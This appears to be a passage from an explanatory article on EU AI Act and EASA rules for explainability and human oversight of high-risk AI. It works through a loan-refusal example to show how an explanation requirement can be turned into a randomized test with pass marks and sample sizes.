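These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists credit scoring and employment screening among these uses, and logging and human oversight among the delayed duties. Other high-risk systems, such as those embedded in regulated products, have until 2028.

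Articles 12 to 14 don't apply to every AI system that needs oversight. For example, Annex III doesn't list content moderation, so a probe that flags requests to a general chatbot isn't covered just because moderators act on its flags.

The three articles also don't require a provider to prove that an explanation improves oversight. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and a provider could include a test with users. But the Act doesn't specify an experiment that compares how operators perform with and without the explanation. A provider might therefore satisfy Article 13 with an explanation that users find clear but that doesn't help them notice errors.

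Technical standards could close this gap. FEDIL says the delay is meant to leave time to complete standards and guidelines before enforcement begins. A standard that required only that an explanation be present and understandable would leave open whether operators can catch the system's mistakes, since participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues understood the simple model and still missed its mistakes.

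### Guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing more specific rules for aircraft and air traffic systems. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

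EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes the work as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It builds on an EASA concept paper that defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and timing. Timing is important for pilots. A full account of a model's reasoning may help an accident investigator, but a pilot with ten seconds to respond may need only a warning that a sensor reading is outside the system's tested range.

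The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. This is a reasonable condition for approving a system, but the apartment experiments suggest that a cockpit display shouldn't show the crew everything a certification engineer needs to see.

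### From "explainable" to a requirement one can test

"The system shall be explainable" is a poor requirement because almost any explanation satisfies it. Ward suggests asking what needs explaining, when and for whom. What needs explaining might be the learning algorithm, the model's overall logic, the logic of the whole system or a single decision. An explanation may be needed during development or in operation, including for cases where the model is known to perform poorly. The guidance sets no test or pass mark, so engineers have to add them.

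A lender might use an additive model to recommend whether to grant a consumer loan. The model's built-in explanation lists how much each input, such as income or missed payments, contributed to the result. Applying Ward's questions narrows the requirement to explaining a single decision to a loan officer in normal operation. The lender then has to specify what the officer decides, such as whether to accept a recommended refusal or send it for a second review.

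Tests should give operators as much time per case as they have at work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Khera and colleagues, in an editorial on the trial with the biased model, warned that time pressure would probably add to errors from automation bias. If officers normally have four minutes for each application, a test without a time limit would overstate how many errors they catch.

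The lender needs a pass mark that limits both missed errors and unnecessary reviews. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. If officers caught 70% of the wrong refusals and sent 10% of the correct ones for review, they would create 112 second reviews, 14 of them for refusals that were actually wrong. If the lender can't staff that many reviews, it has to change the pass mark or improve the model.

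With these choices made, the requirement could read:

> When the system recommends refusing a consumer loan, a loan officer with one day of training shall decide within four minutes whether to accept the refusal or send it for a second review. In a randomized test on new applications, officers who see the explanation shall send for review at least 70% of wrong refusals and at most 10% of right ones. They shall also catch significantly more wrong refusals than officers who see only the recommendation and the model's confidence.

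Only the last sentence tests the explanation. Without it, the system could pass because the officers are skilled or the planted errors are obvious. The comparison group sees the model's confidence because Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to it brought no significant benefit.

To run the test, the lender can plant errors in old applications, such as an income in the wrong currency or a credit record that belongs to someone else. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' catch rates, the number of wrong refusals each group has to judge is about

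n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For catch rates of 60% and 70%, n is 353. If each officer judges 40 applications, including eight wrong refusals, each group needs 45 officers. More are needed if some officers are consistently better than others, because eight decisions by one person then provide less information than eight by different people. A moderate correlation of 0.1 between one officer's decisions would raise the requirement to about 75 officers per group.

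Officers may also be more alert in the test than at work, because 20% of the test applications contain an error, compared with 2% in ordinary use. After launch, the lender can add a few applications with known errors to the normal queue, without letting them affect real customers, and track how many the officers catch. The logs should record whether the officer opened the explanation and how long the decision took, along with the version and score records that a robustness auditor needs.

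If the officers who see the explanation catch no more errors than the comparison group, the lender may still want to keep the explanation, because a refused applicant can use it to contest the decision. But the lender shouldn't count it as a safeguard against wrong refusals. The lender would need another safeguard, such as an automatic check for implausible incomes or a second officer to review unusual applications.
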